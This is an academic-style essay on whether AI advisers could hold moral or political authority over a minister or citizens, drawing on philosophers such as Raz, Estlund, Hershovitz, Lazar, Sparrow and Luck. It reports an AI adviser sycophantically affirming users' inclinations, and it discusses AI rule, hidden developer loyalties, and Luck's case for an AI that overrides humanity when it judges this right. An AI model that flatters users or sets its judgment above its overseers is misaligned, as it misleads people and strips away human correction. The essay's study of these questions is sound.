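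People already take advice from AI on subjects where one might expect them to want to decide for themselves. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76 percent of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with about 60 percent of the control group. Among people who had called their problem very severe, 62 percent did so. People followed health advice most often (73 percent) and career advice least often (65 percent).

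People can follow advice and still choose for themselves. People in the trial could turn the advice down, and about a quarter did. The trial also gives little reason to think they would do better by treating the advice as binding, since those who had discussed a problem were no better off in the long run than those who had chatted about hobbies.

### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Many philosophers think people should also make moral judgments themselves. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that relying on someone's word that an act is wrong leaves a person without moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and judge similar cases. A woman who gives up meat only because a trustworthy friend told her that eating it is wrong can do neither. On Hills's view, she may do the right thing, but not for the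 reasons that make it right, so her action lacks moral worth.

Suppose the AI adviser tells the minister that a child should get the last intensive-care bed ahead of an 80-year-old man, and she accepts this without knowing why. She won't be able to explain the decision to the man's daughter. She will also have to ask the AI again when the choice is between two 40-year-olds, one of whom has a disability.

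But an adviser can explain itself at any length, so Hills's argument counts only against accepting its verdicts without the reasons. The explanation doesn't have to reflect how the adviser reached its answer, as long as it identifies what makes the act right. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes a participant who thought an act was categorically wrong until an AI model added that all the people involved had been in the same position. If that consideration is relevant, the participant gained some understanding.

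It is less clear whether people wait for the reasons. In an experiment described in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people even when it gave no argument. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. Both results may be right, since people may notice a poor argument more readily than a missing one.

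In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asks why moral deference seems odd. Nobody minds if you believe a restaurant is on Main Street because a friend said so. But it sounds strange to say that eating meat is wrong and, when asked why, to answer that you have no idea but a reliable friend told you. McGrath has in mind cases where the friend gives only the verdict, with no facts about farms or animals. If there are moral truths and some people are better at finding them, relying on those people should be as sensible as asking for directions.

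Hills answers that morality, unlike following directions, requires understanding. Another possible answer is that people can check directions by walking there, but have no comparable way to identify a moral expert. This answer matters more for AI because it amounts to Raz's knowledge condition. The minister could try to build a track record for the adviser by writing down her moral disagreements with it, reconsidering them a year later, and counting how often she had come to agree with it. But if the adviser had spent the year arguing with her, her changes of mind might show only that it was persuasive.

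#### How people rate AI moral advice

High ratings might seem to provide the missing record. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 answer twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, the New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions, in Appiah's style. In a pilot, 187 people, including clergy and academics with expertise in ethics, compared his answers with GPT-4's without knowing who had written them. They found GPT-4's more useful 57 percent of the time.

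The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups. Those who saw only the dilemmas wanted advice from an AI system in 27 percent of cases. Those who read both answers found the AI's more useful in 47 percent of cases when labels showed who wrote each answer, and in 54 percent when there were no labels. The rise from 27 to 47 percent may be partly due to the wording of the questions, because the first group was asked whom they would rather hear from, not which answer was more useful. The difference between 47 and 54 percent is more reliable evidence that people rate the same advice lower when they know a machine wrote it.

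Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, also found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than The Ethicist's. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised caution about such findings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes GPT-4's high ratings in an earlier comparison with undergraduates to its writing style. Even if style had no effect, the ratings would show only which advice people like, and a person who needs moral advice may be a poor judge of it.

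There is also evidence that AI systems have moral leanings. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, researchers gave 13 dilemmas to four language models and 285 Americans, and the models had a much stronger preference for inaction than the people did. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian between versions, giving more weight to the total good relative to individual rights. A minister who followed such a system's moral advice might change her policy on who gets the last intensive-care bed because the developer had released an update.

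#### When a mistake would wrong someone else

David Enoch's account of commands leaves little room for an AI adviser to issue them, but he defends moral deference. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), he argues that people ought to reduce the risk of wronging others, and so ought to rely on a better moral judge when doing so would reduce that risk. He accepts that a person who has to rely on someone else's moral judgment lacks something, but other people bear the consequences if she decides wrongly.

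If the minister would wrong a patient in 20 out of 100 hard cases by following her own conscience, and in 5 by following the adviser, then insisting on her own understanding would wrong 15 more patients, so Hills's argument looks weak here. The minister can seek the understanding afterwards, and in an epidemic she may have to wait until then. Hills's argument is stronger when a person has time to think and a mistake would do little harm.

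Enoch's argument applies only if the adviser is the better moral judge, and an adviser that adapts to its user may not be. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Of the 572 participants, including the human advisers, some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than the human ones. They planned to give the charity £26 on average after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no discussion, but these differences could be due to chance.

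The AI advisers affirmed what the user was inclined to do in 87 percent of conversations, and the human advisers in 47 percent. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it named a figure to a user, it suggested £37 on average, about the same as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model came to resemble its users by accommodating them. If the minister's adviser did this, the minister would be deferring partly to herself, and her patients would get little of the protection Enoch has in mind.

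### Deciding for other people

A mother can ignore even the best advice when she names her baby, but she can't refuse antibiotics for a baby with meningitis just because she wants to decide for herself. Parents have some claim to make choices for their children because doing so is part of being a parent, but that claim gives way when the child could suffer serious harm.

The minister has a much weaker claim to decide for herself how hospital beds are allocated. Allocating them isn't a way of shaping her own life, and self-expression isn't the purpose of her job. If the adviser picked the same allocation she would have picked, she would lose nothing that should count against a patient's health. The public might lose something, since citizens may want people they elected to make such decisions, but that loss concerns how a community governs itself, not her autonomy.

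The minister can still appeal to the autonomy of the people she decides for. Suppose the adviser recommends closing small maternity wards because large ones are slightly safer. Some women would accept a small extra risk to give birth near their families, and that choice is about their own lives. The minister could keep some small wards open for their sake. The argument would be weaker if the money came from cancer care, because the choice would then leave other patients worse off.

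She also has to decide whose ethics the adviser applies. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. The ethicist rated each possible response by four duties, including respect for autonomy, and the program worked out a rule that fitted the verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. If she used a system like that to decide between a child and a man of eighty, she would be choosing one ethicist's answer for the whole country.

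She could instead settle the priorities herself, publish them, and ask the adviser to check each allocation against them. The public might prefer this. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found in an experiment that its 302 participants accepted AI more readily for checking that others meet moral standards than for making moral decisions. Many thought AI had no ulterior motives, but an adviser with a hidden loyalty would have them.

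She may be unable to bring herself to sign some recommendations, such as one to take beds away from dying patients. She can't defend an override by saying that the decision is hers, but nobody can reasonably require her to do what she believes is a grave wrong. Resigning would keep her conscience clear without making patients suffer if she is mistaken. If she stays in office and overrides the adviser, she owes those patients a reason that concerns them, for example that the adviser gave no weight to a promise the hospital made them.

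## Would a superior AI adviser have the right to rule a community?

The minister's autonomy gives her little claim to make public decisions herself. But she holds office because citizens elected her government, and they may have a stronger claim to govern themselves. Suppose the adviser's proposals on hospitals, taxes and schools have turned out better than parliament's laws, and a new party wants the proposals to become law without a vote.

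Such a party would find support. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans, more than 75 percent of Chinese respondents, 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Britons favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI.

The party could ask parliament to delegate its power to the adviser, in which case any authority the adviser had would come from parliament. Or it could make the bolder claim that the adviser already has a right to rule because it would rule better. This is a version of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, which Plato defended in arguing that philosophers should be kings. Raz's main test, the normal justification thesis, seems to support the bolder claim. At least if most people already followed the adviser's laws, each citizen might act better on the reasons that apply to her by following them too than by judging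 for herself.

### The expert and the boss

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* sets out an argument for epistocracy that the philosopher David Estlund constructed in order to reject. Its premises are that some political decisions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on how anyone reached them, and that some people are more able than others to recognise the better ones. Its conclusion is that government would be more legitimate if those people held most or all of the power.

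In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund grants that some people know best but denies that this gives them a right to command. He calls inferring such a right from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. Even when an expert is right, the people she wants to command can still ask who made her their boss. Darwall similarly argues that a financial expert lacks the standing to make demands of her client.

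Raz's test is a theory of when better judgment does give someone authority, so he has not simply overlooked this step. To rule out theories like Raz's, Estlund needs a further principle. He proposes that power over others is legitimate only if it has a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. Some objections do not count, such as a slave owner's objection to laws against slavery. But a person whose view is neither vicious nor irrational has a kind of veto, even if she is mistaken.

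Most proposals for rule by the wise fail this requirement. If a country gave extra votes to graduates, someone could suspect that graduates share blind spots about people who left school early, and Estlund thinks she would not have to prove it. He thinks democracy avoids the objection because it does not rank citizens by wisdom. He also thinks a democracy must tend to make better decisions than chance would, since a coin toss treats everyone equally too.

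An AI adviser changes which objections are reasonable. If its results were public, nobody could reasonably deny that it forecasts flu better than parliament does. But Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that epistocrats have no way to identify who is politically competent, and competence in politics plausibly includes caring about the right things. Accurate forecasts would not show that the adviser had correctly weighed a child's needs against an old man's, or that it had no hidden loyalty to its developer. A citizen who doubted either of these would have a qualified objection, and on Estlund's principle the adviser would have no right to rule her.

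The principle is the weakest part of this argument. Mulligan contends that objections of this kind would defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government. Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy*, similarly argues that the reasoning behind the complaint about graduates applies more widely than its supporters intend. Someone who has studied the adviser's record, and thinks it unjust to let ill-informed voters decide cancer policy, is neither vicious nor irrational, so she would seem to have a veto over democracy. Estlund could narrow the range of qualified views to exclude her, but that might also exclude the citizen who doubts the adviser.

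Democracy does need a justification for its power over people who lose the vote. Estlund himself doubts that anyone will show that democratic arrangements, as such, never rule people against their will. But his point about experts does not depend on the principle. The adviser's record is evidence about which laws would be good, but the party still has to explain why anyone would have a duty to obey the adviser.

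### Why people care how governments decide

Patients seldom care whether their doctor found the right treatment in a journal or by phoning a colleague. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, observes that people judge governments differently, and object when ministers settle even a good law behind closed doors. Under Raz's test, how an authority decides matters only if it affects the quality of its directives, so a government that rigged its elections could pass by ruling well. Hershovitz thinks such a government would lack legitimacy, and that a democracy could have legitimacy despite failing the test.

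Hershovitz also thinks it is misleading for Raz to start by asking what entitles some people to rule others. In an ideal democracy citizens bind themselves, much as a football team's members do when they decide together which tournament to enter. Hershovitz admits that real democracies fall short of this, and that someone has to explain why a decision binds the people who voted against it.

Part of his case is that governments shape people's lives so thoroughly that anyone without a say in government has less control over her own life. Taking part in politics can also develop people's judgment, while exclusion may leave them resigned. And a vote respects people as equals, because moral experts are hard to identify and nobody generally has a better claim than anyone else to settle moral questions. This last argument would be weaker if the adviser were a proven moral expert, because citizens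 could no longer say that nobody was better placed to decide. But they would still have less control over their lives if they had no say.

Raz's defenders could try to count these considerations among the reasons his test covers. Citizens have reason to respect fair procedures, so perhaps they act better on their reasons by obeying governments that use such procedures. Hershovitz rejects this reply because a test that accommodated every objection in this way would no longer compete with any other theory of legitimacy.

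Raz's independence condition, which he published three years later, accommodates them better. Hershovitz's claim that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right" is almost that condition, applied to a community instead of an individual. Raz had already accepted that opportunities to participate can justify tolerating somewhat worse government. But he added that democracy's legitimacy depends on its ability to deliver sound decisions, whereas Hershovitz thinks its legitimacy comes mainly from something else.

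Thomas Christiano, who gave the example of George and the overseer, bases democracy's authority on equality. People disagree about justice, and each person's opinions tend to favour the interests and experiences she knows best. If one group's judgment settled the law, everyone else would have grounds to suspect that their interests had counted for less. An equal say lets each citizen see that her society treats her as an equal. So someone who ignores a democratic law merely because she is sure it is wrong treats her judgment as worth more than her neighbours'.

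Daniel Viehoff puts more weight on how citizens relate to each other. To adapt his idea, imagine three flatmates who vote on how warm to keep the flat. If one of them loses the vote and turns up the thermostat anyway, he is using his access to the controls to rule the other two, even if he is right about the temperature. By going along with the vote, the flatmates avoid ruling one another.

### How much worse can a fair procedure be?

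*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), a paper on whose values developers should build into AI systems, notes that defenders of democracy often don't make clear whether they object to the results of expert rule or to expert rule itself, however good its results. Instrumentalists such as Richard Arneson think only the results matter. They deny that a procedure with much worse results can bind people merely because it gives them all an equal say.

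Suppose a country has 40 million voters, and its parliament's hospital laws lead to 400 more deaths each winter than the adviser's would. If the adviser took over, each voter would lose a tiny share of influence, and those 400 people would live. A patient on the waiting list might reasonably object to dying so that others can keep their say over hospital laws.

Hershovitz grants part of this, saying that a fair procedure that consistently produced disasters might undermine the autonomy and respect that led people to want fair procedures. Democracies also treat competence as relevant, since they do not let young children vote.

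But the instrumentalist's reply does not establish that the adviser may rule. If a democratic law is so bad that it binds nobody, citizens do not acquire a duty to obey whoever would have written a better one. For example, people might be free to ignore a disastrous curfew without having to obey the epidemiologist who opposed it.

Instrumentalists also need to compare the adviser's rule with a parliament that has the adviser's help. Suppose that on 100 bills the adviser's draft is better 90 times and parliament's own draft is better 10 times. A parliament that adopts the adviser's draft in 80 of those 90 cases, and keeps its own in 5 of the other 10, gets the better law 85 times. Rule by the adviser would produce the better law 90 times, which is 80 more than an unaided parliament but only 5 more than an advised one. Those 5 laws could still matter enormously if one of them concerned a pandemic.

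Lechterman thinks a consistent instrumentalist must go further and accept that handing political decisions to an AI system would become a moral obligation if it governed better and engineers had overcome the problems of today's systems, such as bias and vulnerability to hacking and manipulation. He does not endorse this conclusion, but uses it to argue that people who find it troubling need a firmer foundation for democracy than the results it produces.

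### Does equality matter if the ruler is not a person?

Lechterman doubts that equality can supply those foundations. He imagines an "algocrat", an AI system that has read everything in digital form and governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good. When a country gives some citizens more power than others, it implies that those citizens are wiser or matter more. But the algocrat would not be a citizen. It would not live among its subjects or enjoy privileges as a reward for ruling, and its intellectual superiority would be beyond doubt.

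If that is right, Viehoff's argument is much weaker, because none of the flatmates rules the others when a machine sets the thermostat. Christiano's argument is somewhat weaker too, because the adviser does not belong to a class or region whose interests it would naturally favour. All citizens would be equal under the adviser's rule, but only because none of them would have any power.

This equality depends on nobody controlling the adviser. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, notes that the head of the company behind COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, could influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Whoever trained and updated a ruling adviser would have similar power over far more decisions. Citizens would then be unequal again, and Christiano's worry about biased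 judgment would apply to the engineers. Lechterman's argument needs an adviser that nobody can steer, which would also prevent anyone from correcting it.

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, agrees that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively. He thinks one objection still defeats every form of epistocracy, namely that people need an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together, and no epistocracy gives them that opportunity.

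If a country closes its cruel asylums after twenty years of campaigns, inquiries and elections, its citizens have done something together that they can be proud of. If an AI adviser had closed them on its first day in power, the patients would have been better off, but the citizens would have achieved nothing together. A few of them might still have led admirable lives, which is why Donahue distinguishes a people from the individuals who belong to it.

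It is doubtful that this achievement matters enough to justify the wait. The patients spent twenty years in the asylums in the meantime, and few of them would accept their neighbours' moral growth as a reason for the delay. Enoch defends moral deference on similar grounds. Donahue's objection is more persuasive for decisions such as how a town should commemorate a war, where a slower or worse choice would seriously harm nobody. The objection also concerns whether to install an AI ruler in the first place. It is less clear that, once the AI was in power, a citizen could ignore a good law against cruelty on the ground that her compatriots had not achieved it themselves.

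Lechterman describes a related loss, which some philosophers explain in terms of collective self-determination. Citizens could no longer see their society as their own creation, and would be alienated from it even if its laws served them well. He leaves open how much this matters, and expects that many people would accept it in exchange for much less injustice.

### Laws that nobody can explain

Danaher objects to what he calls algocracy, meaning government in which algorithms shape and limit how people take part in decisions, whether or not officials still sign them. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing the scope for both.

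Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is space. Workers know that the system saves space and time, but they cannot find anything unless the software plots a route. Danaher fears that public decisions will become similarly hard to understand as convenient systems are adopted one at a time. Commercial secrecy, machine learning and the interaction of many programs would each add to the difficulty.

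Danaher argues that when a government coerces citizens, they need to know more than the purpose of a system, which is all the warehouse workers need to know. To respect citizens as moral equals, the government must let them scrutinise the factors that lead to its decisions, although not every technical detail.

Danaher's first premise is open to challenge, because few citizens understand how their government arrives at its budget. He could reply that an opposition politician or a journalist can find out and object on their behalf, and that nobody could do this with a sufficiently opaque adviser. He doesn't conclude that governments should abandon algorithms, because algorithms may decide more accurately than officials do, and perhaps with less prejudice. He therefore thinks societies face a real loss whether they use algorithms or not.

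Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties that rulers owe the public. A minister who hides her reasons, for instance, may be evading her duty to answer to voters. Volkov thinks algorithmic decision-makers are not subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so opponents of algocracy need different grounds.

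This reply works best against a system with no people running it. A parliament would have to install the adviser and an agency would have to run it, and both would owe the public an explanation for their actions. If the agency closed a ward and could say only that the adviser had chosen it, the agency would fail in its own duty. And if the adviser could not owe its subjects anything, that looks like a reason to deny that it has authority over them.

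Lazar puts the duty to explain on the people who use such systems. He argues that power over others is acceptable only if people use it for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the right to use it. In a democracy, that right comes from citizens' authorisation. Reasonably competent citizens must also be able to find out whether the people who govern them follow proper procedures and have the right to govern.

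To show why, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. You have no way to tell whether she is a constable, so Lazar thinks she has no authority over you, although the town tried to give her some. Raz's knowledge condition would give the same result.

Lazar mostly wants non-technical explanations. Citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data it uses, who chose them and whether it treats like cases alike. His example is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of demands for repayment of benefits. An explanation of its decisions showed that it averaged people's incomes under a rule it should not have applied. An AI adviser could meet Lazar's requirements even if no human could follow every step of its calculations.

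Lazar also argues against relying on reasons that nobody understands. A man who bases every decision on his horoscope, and by luck chooses rightly, determines his own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He thinks the same is true of a community that follows an opaque system. But the comparison depends on the horoscope being worthless. If the man relied on a doctor whose record he had checked, he would have good grounds for his choices even if he could not follow her reasoning, and his life would seem much more his own.

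Lazar considers a similar objection, that patients rightly prefer an effective treatment that doctors can't explain to a weaker one that they can. He replies that medicine has clinical trials, and that patients have reason to trust doctors whose interests match theirs. Governments often lack these advantages. This answers the objection for criminal sentencing or constitutional reform, but less fully for flu forecasts, where the public can check the results.

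### Can citizens authorise an AI to rule them?

In that case, the party might hold a referendum. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a country whose politicians begin to copy the policies of an AI system called Landru because everyone agrees that they are far better than the politicians' own. When a politician departs from Landru's guidance and things go badly, the outraged citizens vote to let Landru make every policy decision automatically. Slater stipulates that Landru's laws are the ones people would choose if they were fully informed.

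Slater still thinks something would be missing, because citizens would no longer authorise the decisions. An employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking can feel wronged, even if he would have chosen the same furniture. If he had told her to decide such things, she would not wrong him, but he might feel he had no real part in the choice. Slater values authorisation because he thinks a group, like a person, has autonomy. He would allow AI systems to draft laws as long as the community understands them and approves them, perhaps by a vote.

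The step from the employer to a country is questionable, because the employer is one person with one set of wishes, whereas a referendum leaves a minority who never authorised anything. But citizens do not approve most of the decisions that bind them now either. They elect a government, whose ministers decide thousands of matters that voters have never heard of. If one election can authorise all of that, it is hard to see why one referendum could not authorise Landru.

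One difference is that voters can dismiss a government. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation among people who are relatively equal. If people thought a system was superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgment, so their authorisation would in effect become unconditional.

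A constitution could prevent part of this by making the adviser's power lapse every five years unless voters renewed it. Voters could see that hospital waits had doubled without being as intelligent as the adviser. But on matters where they could not tell good results from bad, they might renew its power out of habit, which would make the vote a poor check. Citizens' authorisation therefore means more on subjects where the adviser's record also satisfies the knowledge condition.

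### Authority over the minister but not over citizens

Most of these objections protect citizens, but the minister is in a different position when she acts as a minister. Waldron (2003), in *Authority for Officials*, points out that questions of authority arise between officials or institutions as well as between officials and subjects. He discusses the principle of institutional settlement, which holds that when the proper body has reached a decision by the proper procedure, other officials should accept it until someone changes it in the proper way. For example, a tax inspector has to apply parliament's tax code even if she could write a better one.

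A rule that bound the minister to the adviser's allocation would not take away anything she is entitled to as a citizen, such as her vote. Britain already has a similar arrangement for parliamentary constituency boundaries. Independent commissions recommend the boundaries, and since 2020 ministers have had to implement the recommendations without changing them or asking parliament to approve them.

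So parliament could use its own authority to bind the minister to the adviser's allocations, while the adviser would have no authority over citizens. Citizens could keep campaigning against the allocations and vote for a parliament that would repeal the law.

Without such a law, the principle of institutional settlement counts against the adviser. Parliament has given the decision to the minister. The adviser's better record is a good reason for parliament to change the law, but the decision remains the minister's until parliament does so.

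Authority over officials would also give the adviser power over citizens. If it set tax rates that officials had to apply, citizens would have to pay those rates, even though only parliament's law obliged them to. The more officials the adviser bound, the more it would determine how citizens live.

The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) treats resistance within government as a safeguard. Officials who raise objections and judges who block orders slow down a government that is acting hastily or tyrannically. A minister legally required to sign an allocation cannot do this, and if the same law bound every department, they would all lose the safeguard. Parliament could keep some of it by letting a minister refuse an allocation, as long as she published her reasons and parliament could overrule her.

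## If leaders freely follow an AI's advice, who rules?

Suppose parliament passes no such law and leaves the decision with the minister, who has freely signed the adviser's allocation every winter for eight years. Whether she still governs the hospitals depends on how much influence advice can have before it becomes a command, and on what she would need in order to stop following it.

### Counsel and command

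Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, thought people confuse counsel with command because both can be phrased as "do this". Someone who commands expects the listener to act simply because the speaker wills it, while someone who counsels gives reasons based on the listener's own benefit. Hobbes concludes that a person can be obliged to obey a command, for instance because he has covenanted to obey, but never to follow counsel, since "the hurt of not following it is his own".

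That reason works for the financial expert's client but not for the minister, because patients are hurt if she ignores her adviser. Hobbes also says that counsel takes on the nature of a command if someone covenants to follow it, which fits her case better. She has not made a covenant by signing the adviser's allocation eight times, but promising parliament to sign every future one would come close.

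Hobbes's other remarks mostly support the view that a leader who freely follows an AI's advice is still in charge. He says nobody can claim a right to be another person's counsellor, so she can stop asking whenever she likes. He also says that whoever asks for counsel is its author, so she could not fairly punish a counsellor for answering.

But Hobbes also ranks rulers by how they use advice. The best ruler consults several prudent advisers separately, so that he can interrupt each of them and examine their reasons. The next best relies on his own judgment. The worst must follow the majority of a council, and Hobbes compares him to a tennis player carried to the ball in a wheelbarrow that is heavy and pushed by people who disagree. A fast adviser that never disagreed with itself would remove that objection, but the minister would still not be the one deciding.

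### Advice that one may not safely ignore

Hannah Arendt's *What Is Authority?* derives the Roman word for authority, *auctoritas*, from a verb meaning "to augment". In Cicero's formula, the people held power and the Senate held authority, and the Senate's approval added weight to what others decided. Arendt quotes the historian Theodor Mommsen, who placed this authority between advice and command and called it "an advice which one may not safely ignore". The Senate did not have to give orders or use force to be heard.

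In Pasquino and Harris's collection *The Concept of Authority* (2007), the historian Wilfried Nippel writes that Roman magistrates were expected by custom to bring every matter of public importance to the Senate and then follow its advice. Nippel thinks nobody can say whether the advice bound them in law or only in fact. Another historian, Wolfgang Kunkel, criticized Mommsen's account but could not define the Senate's position either.

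Part of the explanation is that magistrates held office for a year and senators for life. A magistrate who ignored the Senate was defying a body that had dealt with many magistrates before him and would still be there after his term ended. An AI adviser would have a similar advantage over ministers. After a few changes of government, perhaps nobody else in the ministry would remember why a ward closed.

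The Senate also had sources of influence that the adviser lacks. Senators came from powerful families, and Arendt traces their authority to the ancestors who founded Rome. The adviser cannot command the minister, but the public may know its record. If newspapers print its recommendation, she rejects it and patients die, she will probably lose her job, so she cannot safely ignore its advice.

Cicero held that following the Senate's lead took nothing away from the magistrates' role or the people's freedom. He was a senator, so he had an interest in this view. An earlier change in Roman lawmaking also counts against it. Votes of the older popular assembly had become law only when the patrician senators ratified them. From 339 BC, those senators had to ratify legislation before the vote, so the requirement survived but controlled nothing. Nippel compares this to the British monarch's assent to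 acts of parliament, which the law still requires but no monarch has refused since 1707.

### Does the signature still count?

Nobody thinks the monarch governs Britain by signing its laws. If the minister's signature is like the monarch's, the adviser governs the hospitals.

Her defenders can reply that a power may matter even if it goes unused. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal may go a year without touching it, but she is still in control because she would brake if the learner drove at a wall. The monarch is not in control, because it is hard to imagine a bill bad enough to make him refuse. The minister's eight signatures fit either case, so we would have to know what she would have done if one of the allocations had been terrible.

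Her defenders can also point out that she chose the adviser, uses it only for beds and can dismiss it. The adviser settles the allocation, since she would have signed whichever region it favoured, but she may still control the priorities behind it. If she tells it to count a long journey for a frail patient as heavily as a month's wait, allocations change across the country. She is then deciding what the hospitals should achieve and leaving the means to the adviser, as many leaders do with their civil servants without being accused of abdicating.

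The reply to the first point is that the minister's power to refuse would be useless if she and her officials could no longer recognise a terrible allocation, just as a brake is useless to an instructor who cannot see the road. She would never refuse a terrible allocation, however willing she was. Her power would be merely formal, like the monarch's, although for a different reason.

A leader's control over her aims also weakens as her adviser gets further ahead of her. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants as a superintelligent AI might serve us. In one version, the humans may study the world but help the ants only by informing them. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In another version, a human council tries to work out what the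 ants would want if they understood space travel, and its members disagree. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer.

The minister could end up in a milder version of the ants' position. Suppose she has told the adviser to share hospital beds fairly, and it proposes closing most wards and treating patients at home under constant monitoring. Her idea of a fair share of beds does not cover a system in which few people need one. She could work out a new aim, with the adviser explaining as much as she can follow, or she could let it decide what she would have meant. If she keeps letting it decide, it will be choosing her aims as well as the means to them.

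### Is a kind master still a master?

On one theory of freedom, it does not matter how well the adviser would use such a position. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about this try to work out how to make future AI systems friendly, but Sparrow thinks friendliness would not be enough.

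He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as non-domination. On this view, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary if the interferer can do it at will, with nothing forcing it to respect her interests as she understands them. A kind owner's dog may roam the house freely, but only for as long as the owner allows it.

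Sparrow argues that a democratic government can interfere with its citizens without dominating them because its power is "hostage to reason". It must justify its actions in terms citizens accept, and if they are not convinced they can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligent AI could consult people and justify itself to them, but by assumption they could not stop it. Sparrow thinks it would therefore dominate them even if it would never want to harm them. To leave them free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such limits into it. He also warns that permanently fixing its motives might lock in a mistaken idea of people's interests.

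Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test, which holds that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People at the mercy of a superior AI would have a strong incentive to please it. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has strong reason to halt research that might lead to it.

The minister's adviser does not dominate her as long as she can refuse its advice, because it can only recommend. Sparrow's argument begins to apply when refusing becomes impractical, and it may then apply to the adviser's developer before the adviser itself. If the hospitals cannot plan a winter without the software, the company has arbitrary power over the minister, however well it behaves, because it can alter the software, raise its price or withdraw it. She might hesitate to criticise the company in public.

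Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. If there is a God, he could interfere in anyone's choices, nobody could remove him from power, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts the argument should hope that even a perfectly good God does not exist. People who would welcome God's existence have to reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the premise that we should want to be completely free.

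Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, humanity grows decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one, a friendly AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests when appropriate, and it stops the humans. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He says we should want to be "optimally" free, which leaves room for something that interferes only when interfering is right. He compares this to parents' power over their children, but isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

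Luck agrees with Sparrow that the AI would be the master, but denies that this must be bad. His defence depends on the master interfering only when it should. A perfectly good God would do this by definition, but people would have to find out whether an AI did, and if they were wrong they could do nothing about it.

Luck's example also does not show that the minister needs a master. A court can stop her from doing something atrocious, and parliament can change the law the court applies. She is subject to interference she does not personally control, but nobody in the system is beyond challenge. Luck's example depends on all of humanity being wrong at once, so it is a poor guide to who should allocate hospital beds.

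### Checks that fail together

Democracies already give powerful jobs to experts who know more about their subject than most politicians do, while keeping some control over them. A central bank publishes its minutes, its governor answers legislators' questions, and politicians choose the next governor. Each check can make up for weaknesses in the others. If the minutes are vague, legislators can question the governor, and if the answers are evasive, politicians can appoint somebody else.

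Rost argues that such checks would all fail against a radically more capable AI, because each needs overseers who can judge the AI's performance for themselves. People who could not do that would be unable to evaluate its explanations or tell when to replace it. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would therefore fail together, whereas a human institution can fail on one and pass on the others. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by reforming institutions. Rost points out that reform has nothing to correct when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, and that a formal power to override the AI is not enough if people cannot use it in practice.

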